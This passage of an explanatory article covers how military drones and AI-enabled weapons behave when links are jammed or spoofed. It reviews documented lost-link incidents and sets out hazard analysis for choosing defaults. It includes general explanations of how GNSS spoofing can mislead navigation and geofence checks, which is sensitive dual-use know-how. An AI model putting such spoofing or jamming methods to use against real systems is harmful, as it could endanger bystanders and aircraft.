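# Fail-safe behaviour and red teaming for military AI under degraded communications and contested spectrum

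## What a military AI system loses when its links are attacked

Military AI is software that does part of the work of a pilot, a gunner or an intelligence analyst, such as steering a drone or picking vehicles out of a video feed. The people responsible for the system are usually somewhere else, anywhere from the next trench to another continent, connected to it by a radio link. In wartime an opponent will try to break that link, fake the satellite signals the system uses to navigate, and deceive its cameras and radars.

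Armed forces describe the resulting conditions as "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited", or DDIL, a phrase the Royal Australian Air Force uses in its teaching material on military AI. "Degraded communications" is a plainer name for links that are slow, intermittent, delayed, untrustworthy or absent. "Contested spectrum" means radio frequencies on which an opponent is jamming, imitating or listening to signals. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Kunertova (2026) expects both problems to grow as NATO comes to rely on AI, and points to the jamming and communications blackouts that already shape combat in Ukraine.

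The systems at stake range from weapons to headquarters software. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area and dives once it has a target. Defensive weapons shoot down incoming missiles and drones, often with only seconds to do it. Uncrewed vessels patrol or carry weapons for days at a time. Decision-support software runs at headquarters and fires no weapons, but it depends on links as heavily as any drone because it merges reports from many sensors into one picture and suggests how to respond.

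### What the links carry

A single drone may use several links at once, on different frequencies and in different directions, and an attack may take down one and leave the others working.

| What the link carries | Usual direction | What stops when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Operator to system | New routes, new tasks and approvals to fire no longer arrive; the last instructions stand |
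| Abort orders | Operator to system | Nobody can call off an attack already under way |
| Video and other sensor data | System to operator | The operator no longer sees the target, or who has walked into the frame |
| Telemetry (speed, fuel, faults, weapon status) | System to operator | The operator cannot tell whether the vehicle is healthy or whether the last order arrived |
| Position and time | Satellites to system | Navigation drifts, and functions that need an accurate clock begin to fail |
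| Target updates | Headquarters and other units to system | The stored picture of enemy, friendly and civilian positions grows old |
| Software and data updates | Maintainers to system | Known faults stay in place and recognition models stay out of date |

An operator sends an abort order only to stop an attack, so the weapon receives no signal both when the operator is content for the attack to continue and when jamming blocks the order to stop it. Video and command links can also fail separately. A pilot who loses only the command link can watch but not intervene. If only the video fails, the pilot can still send commands, but the scene may have changed since the last image.

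Systems use position and time for more than navigation. In *GPS Interference*, the record of a briefing at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Christina Clausnitzer lists communication, surveillance, safety and automation among the functions that depend on a valid signal from the American GPS or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Many military radios hop between frequencies on a schedule that sender and receiver must share. If the radios take the time for that schedule from satellites, an attack on satellite navigation can eventually cut the unit's radio link too.

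Target updates matter most where one unit finds the target and another strikes it. Kunertova describes a Ukrainian practice in which a unit posts a sighting on an encrypted network and whichever unit is available takes the job. If the network fails after the posting, the striking unit has only the original sighting, which becomes increasingly out of date. The loss of software updates takes longer to have an effect but matters in a long war. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on such weapons, requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new data, but a vessel that has been out of contact for a week will not have received any update made in that time.

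### Why a false signal is harder to handle than a missing one

Links routinely fail without enemy action, such as when a hill or building blocks the signal, a vehicle moves out of range, or an aircraft banks and points its antenna the wrong way. Messages can also arrive intact but late. Sending a command through a high-orbit communications satellite and receiving the picture that shows its effect takes about half a second, during which a car at 60 km/h moves about eight metres. On a congested network the delay may be many seconds, and an abort order can arrive after the impact.

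An opponent can intercept a link without disrupting it. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, describes the passive side of the field as listening to emissions to detect, identify and locate their source. Any transmission can therefore reveal the position of the drone or its crew. Forces sometimes cut their own links deliberately to avoid this, and a system that keeps trying to reach its operators after losing contact may help the opponent find it.

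Jamming masks a signal with noise. Navigation satellites orbit at around 20,000 km, and their signals are weak when they reach a receiver, so a modest transmitter nearby can overwhelm them. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains that a jammed receiver cannot compute a position, so the navigation system switches to another mode, such as inertial navigation, which adds up the vehicle's measured movements from the last known point. The position error grows with time, but engineers can estimate how fast and plan for it.

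Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that looks genuine. The receiver keeps producing a position, speed and time, all of which may be wrong, and nothing prompts the switch to a backup. For example, if a weapon's software permits attacks only inside a marked area, it can withhold permission when it has no position. But if the position is false by three kilometres, the check may pass while the weapon is over a village outside the area. An opponent who can shift the position can also influence where the vehicle ends up. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists capture in hostile territory and entry into restricted airspace among the possible results.

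The effects of spoofing can outlast the attack. Civil aviation has the best public record of this because airliners now encounter spoofing near war zones. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an aviation study group, counted about 1,500 affected flights a day, up from 300 earlier that year. It concluded that one episode casts doubt on GPS for the rest of the flight. A plausible signal after spoofing is therefore weaker evidence of recovery than a signal that returns after jamming. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports similar official advice that pilots should expect effects to persist and check against non-satellite sources. Signs of interference include time shifts, disagreeing positions and false terrain warnings. The FAA guidance reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* also lists effects on crews, including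 mistrust of flight-deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts, so a false signal can impair both the instruments and the crew's ability to check them.

Cryptography helps, especially for military receivers. The *Survey of Security Challenges* lists authenticated signals, which civilian operators mostly cannot get, as a defence against all types of spoofing. This seems slightly overstated. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) notes that delayed copies of genuine signals can produce a wrong position with no detected anomaly, and authentication does not by itself show that a signal arrived on time, only who made it.

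Foreign interference and internal faults can look alike from inside the system, and Kunertova warns that they become hard to tell apart as AI-enabled systems grow more complex. Designers therefore often have to choose a response that is tolerable in either case.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Engineers have long dealt with failure by designing machines to stop when they break. In a lift, electric current holds the brake open against a spring, which closes the brake if the current fails. On many railways, a small current runs through each section of track and holds a relay closed. A train's wheels divert the current, which opens the relay and turns the signal red. A broken wire or flat battery has the same effect. These designs are fail-safe. A failure delays passengers, but it puts the system in a fail-safe state, the condition its designers judged least harmful in that situation.

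A fail-operational system keeps doing all or part of its job after a failure. An airliner, for example, has several flight-control computers so that it can keep flying if one stops. Gradual degradation falls between fail-safe and fail-operational design. The system gives up functions in a planned order. A reconnaissance drone on a weakening link might switch from live video to still pictures, then to short status messages, while continuing to fly.

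Military systems seldom have a safe state to default to, as a lift does when it stops. A small multirotor drone can hover, but only until its battery runs out. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, and if it comes down it may hit somebody. Returning to base can also be dangerous, because a loitering munition may fly over friendly troops with a live warhead, or a drone may lead the enemy to its launch crew. An uncrewed vessel that cuts its engines drifts, and may enter a shipping lane or be captured and examined by an opponent.

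The difficulty is sharpest with defensive weapons. If a ship's anti-missile gun shuts down whenever it loses the network that identifies friendly aircraft, it will not hit a friendly aircraft, but the crew has no protection against the missile that may follow the jamming. If the gun keeps firing on its own radar alone, the crew is better protected, but an airliner or a returning helicopter is in more danger.

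The Department of Defense addresses this trade-off in its definition of failure, which covers communications degradation, jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as faults and human error. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements (the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target) to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. Under the definition, reducing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". One military argument for this position is that if losing contact always disarms a weapon, an opponent can disable it by jamming and so has every reason to jam. The objection is that a weapon that keeps operating without contact can harm bystanders by mistake, because jamming has cut off the one person who could have stopped it.

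No single fail-safe state addresses both concerns for every system, or even for one system throughout a mission. The least harmful action for an armed drone depends on what it is carrying, what is beneath it, how far an attack has gone and who is relying on it. For example, it should probably land if it is over its own airfield, but landing may be the worst choice over a city.

### What AI changes

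A drone that loses its link can do little beyond following a stored route unless onboard AI lets it perceive its surroundings. Kunertova describes drones that find their position without a satellite signal by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images and combining the result with inertial data. Other software recognises a target and steers the drone towards it. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the Ukraine war carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, where low altitude and nearby jammers make the radio link least dependable. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 18 seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack if the link is down.

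Unlike a dead radio, a military AI system may fail without any visible sign. An image classifier, the software that assigns what a camera sees to a category, normally returns one of the categories in its training data even when the object belongs to none of them, and its confidence score can stay high when it is wrong. Such errors are more likely in unfamiliar conditions. Kunertova points out that developers train most military models on synthetic data or on data from earlier conflicts, which may not fit the current war. Opponents add to the mismatch by blinding or deceiving sensors. In decision-support software, a flood of inaccurate or patternless reports can leave commanders with a tidy display but a worse understanding of the situation.

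These problems tend to occur together, because an opponent who jams the link is often also using smoke, decoys and camouflage. The onboard model then has to work in the conditions its training data covers worst, without the operator who might have caught its errors. However, the experts Kunertova consulted ranked the human as the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power, citing phishing, cognitive bias and the loss of skills. Their ranking is informed opinion rather than measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that restoring the link restores good judgement.

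### Degrees of autonomy, and the red team

How much a lost link matters depends on what the operator was still deciding. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains to lay readers that an autonomous weapon is defined by its function, not its appearance, that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This class includes operator-supervised weapons, which let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks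 rather than any tank of a given model.

An attack on the links affects semi-autonomous and supervised weapons differently. A semi-autonomous missile may need no link after launch, because a human has already chosen the target. But some homing munitions find their target only after launch, and their crews rely on procedure to make it likely that nothing else is in view when the seeker switches on. That becomes less likely if the attack leaves crews with old target data. For supervised weapons, jamming can cut off a supervisor who relies on radio, but not one connected by cable on board a ship. A weapon whose supervisor cannot reach it is operating without supervision until contact is restored, even if it is officially classed as supervised.

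People outside the US defence department use these words loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says writers routinely conflate them, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The US wording may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days.

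A red team plays the opponent and tries to make a system fail, so that its owners learn of the failure before an enemy does. The Royal Australian Air Force describes this as "simulating the enemy". Ordinary testing checks whether a drone returns home when its link drops, while a red team would check whether someone could make it return to the wrong place, or could cut the link when returning does the most harm.

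Anyone specifying or approving such a system does best to make the decisions in order. The first is the lost-link behaviour, which is what the system will do after losing contact for a set time. It comes first because the later work either enforces that choice or tests it. The designers then need a way to detect that a link or sensor has degraded, and a way to keep the software within limits when no operator can correct it. Commanders and lawyers have to settle who may authorise force while contact is lost. Once these decisions are written down, the red team has a specific arrangement to attack, and the testers can measure how often it holds. Their results then go to the officials who decide on fielding (releasing the system for operational use).

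## What fielded systems have done when links failed

Large American drones have a long public record of lost links, because the US armed forces fly them by satellite and investigate serious crashes. A drone that loses its link usually circles until contact returns or, if that takes too long, flies back to its launch base.

The Washington Post's *When drones fall from the sky* reports 418 major drone crashes between September 2001 and the end of 2013, based on accident files obtained under freedom-of-information law. Of these, 194 destroyed the aircraft or did at least $2 million of damage. Crews lost their links around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the accidents the reporters examined. Elsewhere the article gives that share for "the worst crashes" only, so the number of crashes with lost links could be about 50 or more than 100.

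Most lost links last a few seconds and do no harm. Without a count of these, nobody can use the share of crashes that involved a lost link to work out how often a lost link ends in a crash. A lost link may also be a symptom of another failure rather than the cause of the crash. In November 2009 an armed Predator vanished 20 minutes after leaving Kandahar air base in Afghanistan. Troops came across the wreckage five weeks later, and investigators traced the crash to a short circuit that had cut all electrical power.

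The records also have gaps. The military withheld the dates and places of the 224 less costly accidents, the files exclude drones that the CIA flew covertly, and Army safety officials complained in 2013 that commanders were failing to report many mishaps. More than half of the costliest crashes happened in Afghanistan and Iraq, where opponents could rarely jam a satellite link. The figures therefore mostly describe accidental link loss, and an opponent who chose when to cut the link could do much more damage.

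Individual cases are more informative because they show what failed. The five causes are software that never reached its fail-safe state, deception the system did not detect, a wrong default, a correct default used in the wrong place, and operator confusion. Several cases have more than one cause, and the cause of one is still disputed.

### Software that never reached its fail-safe state

The US Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes. On 2 August 2010, its operators at Patuxent River, a naval air station in Maryland, lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight. It should have returned to the airfield at once and landed, a Navy commander said (AVweb, *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*). Instead, it turned northwest, away from the base, and entered the restricted airspace around Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). A Navy spokesman said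 it was about 40 miles from the city (CBS News, *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*). The crew then switched to another ground control station and regained control.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted flights and wrote a software fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed to the error. The evidence for what happened is good, since named Navy officers gave matching accounts to several news organisations. The evidence for the cause is weaker, because the explanation came only from the Navy and before the investigation had finished.

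The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but those hours were a weak test of the lost-link software, which takes over only when contact fails and may have run for a tiny part of them. The crew regained control by switching to a second ground station. The programmed return, which was designed for this situation, played no part in the recovery. Since the second station could reach the helicopter, the helicopter's radio was probably still working.

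On 21 July 2008, a ground station controlling three Predators over Afghanistan lost electrical power. When power returned several minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed, but the third had disappeared. The incident allows a rare side-by-side comparison because the same interruption affected all three at once. The success of two aircraft would have been poor evidence about the third.

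In September 2009 the crew of an armed Reaper, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, lost control of it over Afghanistan. It kept flying across the country instead of circling or returning to base, and US fighters shot it down as it approached Tajikistan. The Washington Post took its account from military records, so the event itself is well attested. Crewed aircraft happened to be within reach of the Reaper, but a drone far out at sea or deep in hostile territory would have no such backstop.

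### Deception that the system may not have detected

The best-known claim of a spoofed military drone concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance aircraft that came down in Iran in late 2011. Early reports on 4 December suggested that Iranian forces had shot it down, but Iranian accounts changed within a day. The Los Angeles Times soon updated its story, *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011), with an Iranian official's claim that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of the aircraft.

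The Christian Science Monitor later published a fuller account, *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. According to an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone, Iranian specialists first jammed its control link, which put it on autopilot. He said they then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to its underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two sites.

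US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the spoofing claim was "ludicrous". A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, however, told The Christian Science Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was possible, though not easy. Security analysts in TechCentral.ie's *Spy drone GPS spoofing claims doubted by security analysts* (2011) also thought an electronic ambush was possible but wanted more details before believing the claim.

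The engineer's account depends on the drone having been set to fly home and land itself when it lost contact. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) says the RQ-170 was set to orbit until the link returned or the fuel ran out, and that spoofing alone probably could not have landed it safely. If the drone was set to orbit, a false position might have shifted the orbit into Iran but would not have started a landing. Running out of fuel and gliding down could also have damaged the drone's underside, with or without spoofing.

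Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version. Iran gained prestige by claiming to have defeated an advanced aircraft, and the United States did not want to publicize a weakness in its navigation. American officials also could not explain how Iran came to have the drone nearly intact. The engineer is anonymous and is the only source for his account, and outsiders could not check the flight computer because Iran held the drone.

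The case is therefore weak evidence that spoofing has captured a military drone. It is still a good test scenario. Testers can find out whether their own aircraft would land at a false home base without settling what happened in 2011. The danger is that jamming triggers the lost-link behaviour, which then relies on a position the opponent can falsify.

### A default meant for a different war

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News, citing an official summary, reported that in another incident a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

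That summary came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. The Board acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, because crews would have no time to consider each target. But in Iraq, the batteries faced only occasional missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying.

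How far a system's missile alarms can be trusted depends on the mix of missiles and friendly flights. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system recognises every missile and misclassifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. In a heavy attack with 500 missiles and 100 friendly flights, it will probably raise no false alarms. With 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, it will raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 10 real ones, so about half of the "missiles" on the screen will be friendly aircraft. The system's error rates are the same in both cases, but trusting it by default is reasonable only in the first.

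The Tornado was lost partly because the Patriot system misclassified it as a missile homing on its radar. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which friendly aircraft carry to answer a coded radio query, should have caught the mistake, but the Board found that IFF "performed very poorly". Fox News reports that its faults were well known and that nobody had corrected them.

The batteries also had little or no contact with other units such as AWACS, the radar aircraft that were tracking friendly flights and could in theory have told them to hold fire. According to SpaceNews, the forces could not combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other sensors on the battlefield. The batteries kept the same permission to fire despite having less information. Unlike the operator of a drone that has lost its link, Patriot crews could still control their launchers. They could have stopped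 the engagement but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

The Board thought troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets, but this would have helped only if they had been able to judge the targets. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had deteriorated. The briefing also called for a way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

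The public evidence on Patriot is stronger than on the RQ-170, because official reviewers criticised their own side's weapon and several of their findings support the same conclusion. But the full report is classified, so it is hard to say how much each failure contributed. The error rate is also uncertain. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives two friendly-fire incidents as 18% of Patriot's engagements, which implies about 11 engagements. If these are treated as independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The 18% figure is enough to show that something was badly wrong in Iraq, but not to predict the rate in another war.

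### A correct default in the wrong place

A boat that loses contact can stop its engines, a less drastic response than any available to a fixed-wing aircraft. Trials off California in 2025 showed that stopping near other vessels can be dangerous.

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel towed them ashore through the night, finishing at nine the next morning. Although no enemy had interfered with the links, the boats had in effect lost contact, because they did not act on the commands they received.

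The parties disagree about how serious this was. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, by the defence journalist Martin Chomsky, Anduril replied that several vessels had needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. The company had a product to defend, yet it confirmed the central facts, so they are fairly secure.

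Two months later, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat in the test, from a different manufacturer, struck its side and vaulted over the deck. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, which two sources verified. The cause is less certain, because the only explanation comes from one anonymous person, who blamed a mixture of human error and software failure, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. It is also unclear whether the first boat was programmed to stop or broke down. Either way, a stationary boat is safe only if everything around it can see it and steer clear, which the second boat did not do.

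The next month, a global Starlink outage cut contact with two dozen uncrewed vessels and left them bobbing off the coast for almost an hour, according to Jeans's *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents. Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* describes an earlier test, in April, in which the network struggled to handle the data that several vehicles were sending. The Navy's report concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load."

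Futurism also quotes the company's claim of more than 99.9% average uptime. Even at that level, a network could be down for almost nine hours a year. More importantly, an outage cuts off every boat on the network at once. If each of 24 boats had a separate link that failed independently 0.1% of the time, the chance that all of them would be cut off at a given moment would be effectively zero. If they share one network, the chance is 0.1%. An uptime average also describes ordinary service, so it doesn't show how the network would perform against an opponent trying to bring it down.

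The Navy lost only an hour when two dozen boats drifted in a test area, but the consequences could have been far worse in a shipping lane. The default may have been reasonable for one boat in open water, but the trials used it where that reasoning no longer applied.

### Operators who did not know what the system was doing

In June 2025 a message sent over a working link caused an accident that a broken link would have prevented. Support vessels were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was switched off, but one surged forward while still attached to the boat towing it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which says an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. In that mode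 the software had to keep the drone 80 metres away from every other object, which may have been impossible on the end of a towline.

The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the drone. It then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his own vessel between them while a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted about three minutes. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the drone boats display their current mode prominently.

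Manson's account relies on the findings of a safety investigation, and Reuters separately reported the capsizing, citing four people familiar with it. Manson stresses the operator's mistake as the cause, while the source who spoke to Reuters also blamed software failures. Both explanations can be true, because a design that lets one mistaken message remove a safety lock is itself faulty. The fixes also suggest a design fault, since both changed the boat and neither relied on operators being more careful.

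Drone crews have also misread aircraft that were sending them correct information. A Predator carrying a missile crashed near Kandahar in January 2010 because its pilot had not realised it was upside down. In August that year another Predator crashed close to the runway after its crew overlooked bright red warnings that its stabilising system was off. Neither accident began with a lost link, but both are relevant to the common plan of handing control back to a human as soon as contact returns, because after an outage the operator has missed part of the flight and has to work out what the aircraft is doing from the same kind of display.

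Frequent harmless outages make it harder to recognise a serious one. Several pilots told investigators that they were so used to losing their links that they seldom worried until a few minutes had passed. One said he began to expect a loss after three to five minutes. Waiting is sensible when most interruptions clear by themselves, but under deliberate attack it would give the opponent those minutes before the pilots suspected anything.

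### What figures from Ukraine can support

Jamming has affected small drones more in Ukraine than anywhere else. Anduril says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled with electronic warfare early in the war, which left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Chomsky reports that the company gave this figure while responding to press coverage of its failed tests, and then described how it had redesigned Ghost using what it learned in Ukraine. A low starting figure makes the later improvement look larger, but the company had little reason to invent an admission that its own products had struggled.

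Taken at face value, the figure means crews needed seven to ten drones per hit on average. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, they would have to launch 15 drones at the higher hit rate, or 22 at the lower, for a 90% chance of at least one hit. Under jamming, the attempts are not independent, because a transmitter that defeats the first drone is likely to defeat the next one flying the same route on the same frequency. Sending more of the same drone can therefore raise the chance of a hit by less than this calculation predicts.

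Both sides have responded by removing the radio link from the most dangerous part of the flight. Some drones unspool a thin optical fibre that carries commands and video between the drone and its operator. Because this link uses no radio signal, an opponent cannot jam it or trace its transmissions. Unlike other responses to jamming, fibre also preserves the operator's ability to abort. However, the spool makes the drone heavier, and the length of the fibre limits its range. The fibre can also snag or snap, so the drone still needs a lost-link behaviour.

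The other response is terminal guidance, in which onboard AI takes over for the last few hundred metres. It cannot help a drone that loses its link before the operator has found a target.

Anduril's figure cannot show how much either method helps. The company says the redesigned aircraft, Ghost X, met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests, but it gives no hit rate to compare with the original 10 to 15%. It also says a US brigade using Ghost X in an exercise performed "300 percent more effectively" than units without it. Anduril does not define effectiveness, and an exercise against American troops may differ greatly from combat against Russian jammers.

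Published comparisons of hit rates depend on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. Jamming stops 40 on the way, the other 60 lock on to a target, and 45 of those hit. The manufacturer can truthfully report a 75% success rate after lock-on, although only 45% of launches hit. If the unit's older drones hit on 15% of launches, the hit rate per launch has tripled, but comparing the manufacturer's 75% with the older drones' 15% would suggest a fivefold improvement. Part of the gain may also come from better crews, easier targets or less jamming.

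Losses to jamming are even harder to count. When a crew's screen goes blank, the drone may have met a jammer, flown behind a hill, had a battery fault or been shot down, and the wreckage usually lies where nobody can examine it. Crews also have video of their successes more often than of their failures, and companies seeking contracts and units that depend on donations both have good reason to publish the successes. Producing a figure that buyers could rely on would require counting every launch, recording separately where each drone lost contact, and comparing guidance methods on similar targets under the same jamming.

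## Choosing what the system does when contact is lost

Designers have to choose a system's lost-link behaviour before launch, because nobody can send it new instructions once the link is gone. Many choose only a single setting for the whole vehicle, such as "return home". That setting controls how a drone moves, but not whether it keeps filming on the way, keeps its radio on, or keeps a missile ready to fire.

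In a fuller procedure, the designers first list the system's functions. For each one, they write down the hazards of continuing without contact and of stopping, then choose a default. They set out the defaults as a table of states, such as "waiting" or "returning", and transitions, the events that move the system from one state to another.

### One decision for each function

Six functions cover most military systems. Tracking means recording where an object is and where it is heading. Nominating means proposing an object as a target, which is separate from attacking it.

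| Function | Hazard of continuing | Hazard of stopping | Starting default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | The vehicle enters airspace or waters where nobody expects it | It falls, drifts or becomes an easy target | Go to a planned holding place |
| Sense | Radar gives away the vehicle's position | The vehicle cannot avoid obstacles or check where it is | Keep cameras on and limit radar |
| Transmit | The opponent can locate the vehicle | Its owners cannot find it or learn of faults | Send short, infrequent messages |
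| Track | A track slides from one object to another | The operator has to search again after the outage | Continue, and record the age of each track |
| Nominate | Proposals pile up from an old picture | The operator loses time after the outage | Store proposals as unreviewed |
| Engage | The weapon hits people an operator would have spared | An incoming threat gets through | Start no new attacks |

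Commanders may allow exceptions to the last row, depending on who has authority to use force while the operator is out of reach. Designers also have to check that the defaults don't conflict. For instance, a vessel that avoids collisions by radar cannot safely sail to its holding place with the radar off.

### Finding the hazards

Experienced engineers can fill in much of that table from memory, but they tend to think of component failures. A lost-link accident can happen even when every part works. For example, the autopilot may correctly fly the return route through an area where friendly gunners are shooting at drones.

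System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind by treating safety as a problem of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Next, they draw a control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. They then work out when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons the system might issue it anyway.

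In a hypothetical example, a surveillance drone's onboard computer starts a return flight after the link has been silent for a set time. The losses to prevent are deaths in the air or on the ground, capture of the drone, and an attack on its launch crew. In the control structure, an airspace controller directs the operator, the operator directs the onboard computer, and the computer directs the autopilot. Each arrow in the diagram shows only that a command can be sent, and the handbook warns against assuming that it will arrive or be obeyed. The diagram alone shows that, during an outage, the controller can still give the operator orders about a drone the operator can no longer direct.

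The handbook gives four ways a command can be unsafe. Here they are for the command "start the return", with a constraint for each.

| Type of unsafe command | Example during an outage | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The battery only just covers the trip home, and the computer is still waiting | The computer must start the return while the battery covers the route and a reserve |
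| Given when it causes harm | Friendly gunners have started firing across the return route since launch | Commanders must keep the route clear until the drone is down |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The drone turns for home before climbing above a ridge | The computer must finish the climb before the turn |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The link flickers on for two seconds and the computer cancels the return | The computer must continue until the link meets its recovery rule |

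The second constraint applies to people rather than the drone, so changes to the drone's software would not satisfy it. Analysts also have to record an unsafe command even if a safeguard against it already exists. For example, they could not drop the first row just because an operator can order a return by hand, since the operator may be missing.

The last step is to work out why a command might go wrong. *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Urano, 2016) applies a close relative of STPA to civil drones crossing an ocean. In one scenario, a drone loses contact and reverts to its agreed contingency route, but air traffic controllers do not notice and see no danger of a collision. Urano's remedy is for the unmanned aircraft system to notify the controllers. In wartime, an opponent may trace a notification sent by the drone. The operator could warn the controllers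 instead, but would need to know the drone's timeout, its route and when it went silent.

Some evidence supports using STPA. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that applied it to a drone flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the "safety" manoeuvre for returning control to the human was possibly unsafe. The result suggests that standard reviews miss control problems, but it does not show how much STPA itself contributed, because any second review by experts would probably have found something.

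The guidebook also warns that the quality of the results depends on the team's skill, and that STPA does not directly produce probabilities. STPA can show that a drone must not turn back too early, but the designers need other methods to decide how many seconds it should wait.

### Staying put or trying to regain contact

Continuing the mission makes sense when the route is already approved and the remaining work needs no human decision. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* describes a 2026 test of this option with software that lets language models command drones. The experimenters killed the commanding program in the middle of a survey. An intermediate server kept the mission going for about four minutes, during which the drone reached four more points on its route. A replacement program then rejoined the mission at 96% complete. The server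 never failed, so the test resembles a computer crash in the control room more than a jammed radio.

If a drone continues its mission after losing contact, the reasons for the mission may change while nobody can send it new orders. Continuing is even worse for a drone that somebody is steering by hand. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual page for a widely used autopilot, explains that such a drone flies on with the last known stick position until the timeout expires, and advises keeping that timeout short.

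Holding means hovering or circling. For most failures, PX4 holds for a set period before doing anything more drastic, which gives the user time to notice and take over. This suits brief interruptions but works badly when the drone is inside a jammer's range, because the link will not come back while the drone stays there, and a drone circling over enemy troops is easy to shoot down.

Climbing helps when a hill or the curve of the earth has blocked the signal. Over flat ground, a drone at 100 metres has a radio horizon of about 41 km, and one at 400 metres about 82 km. But climbing exposes the drone to more jammers and makes it easier to see on radar. Returning to the last place with a good link is often better because it can restore contact whether terrain or a short-range jammer blocked the signal, though it uses battery and time.

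Another unit may be able to take control, as a second ground station did when the Fire Scout helicopter strayed towards Washington. This is a good option when the fault lies in one station or one radio path. But two stations may send conflicting orders, or each may assume the other is in charge. The drone must also authenticate the handover, or an opponent could fake one.

### Returning home

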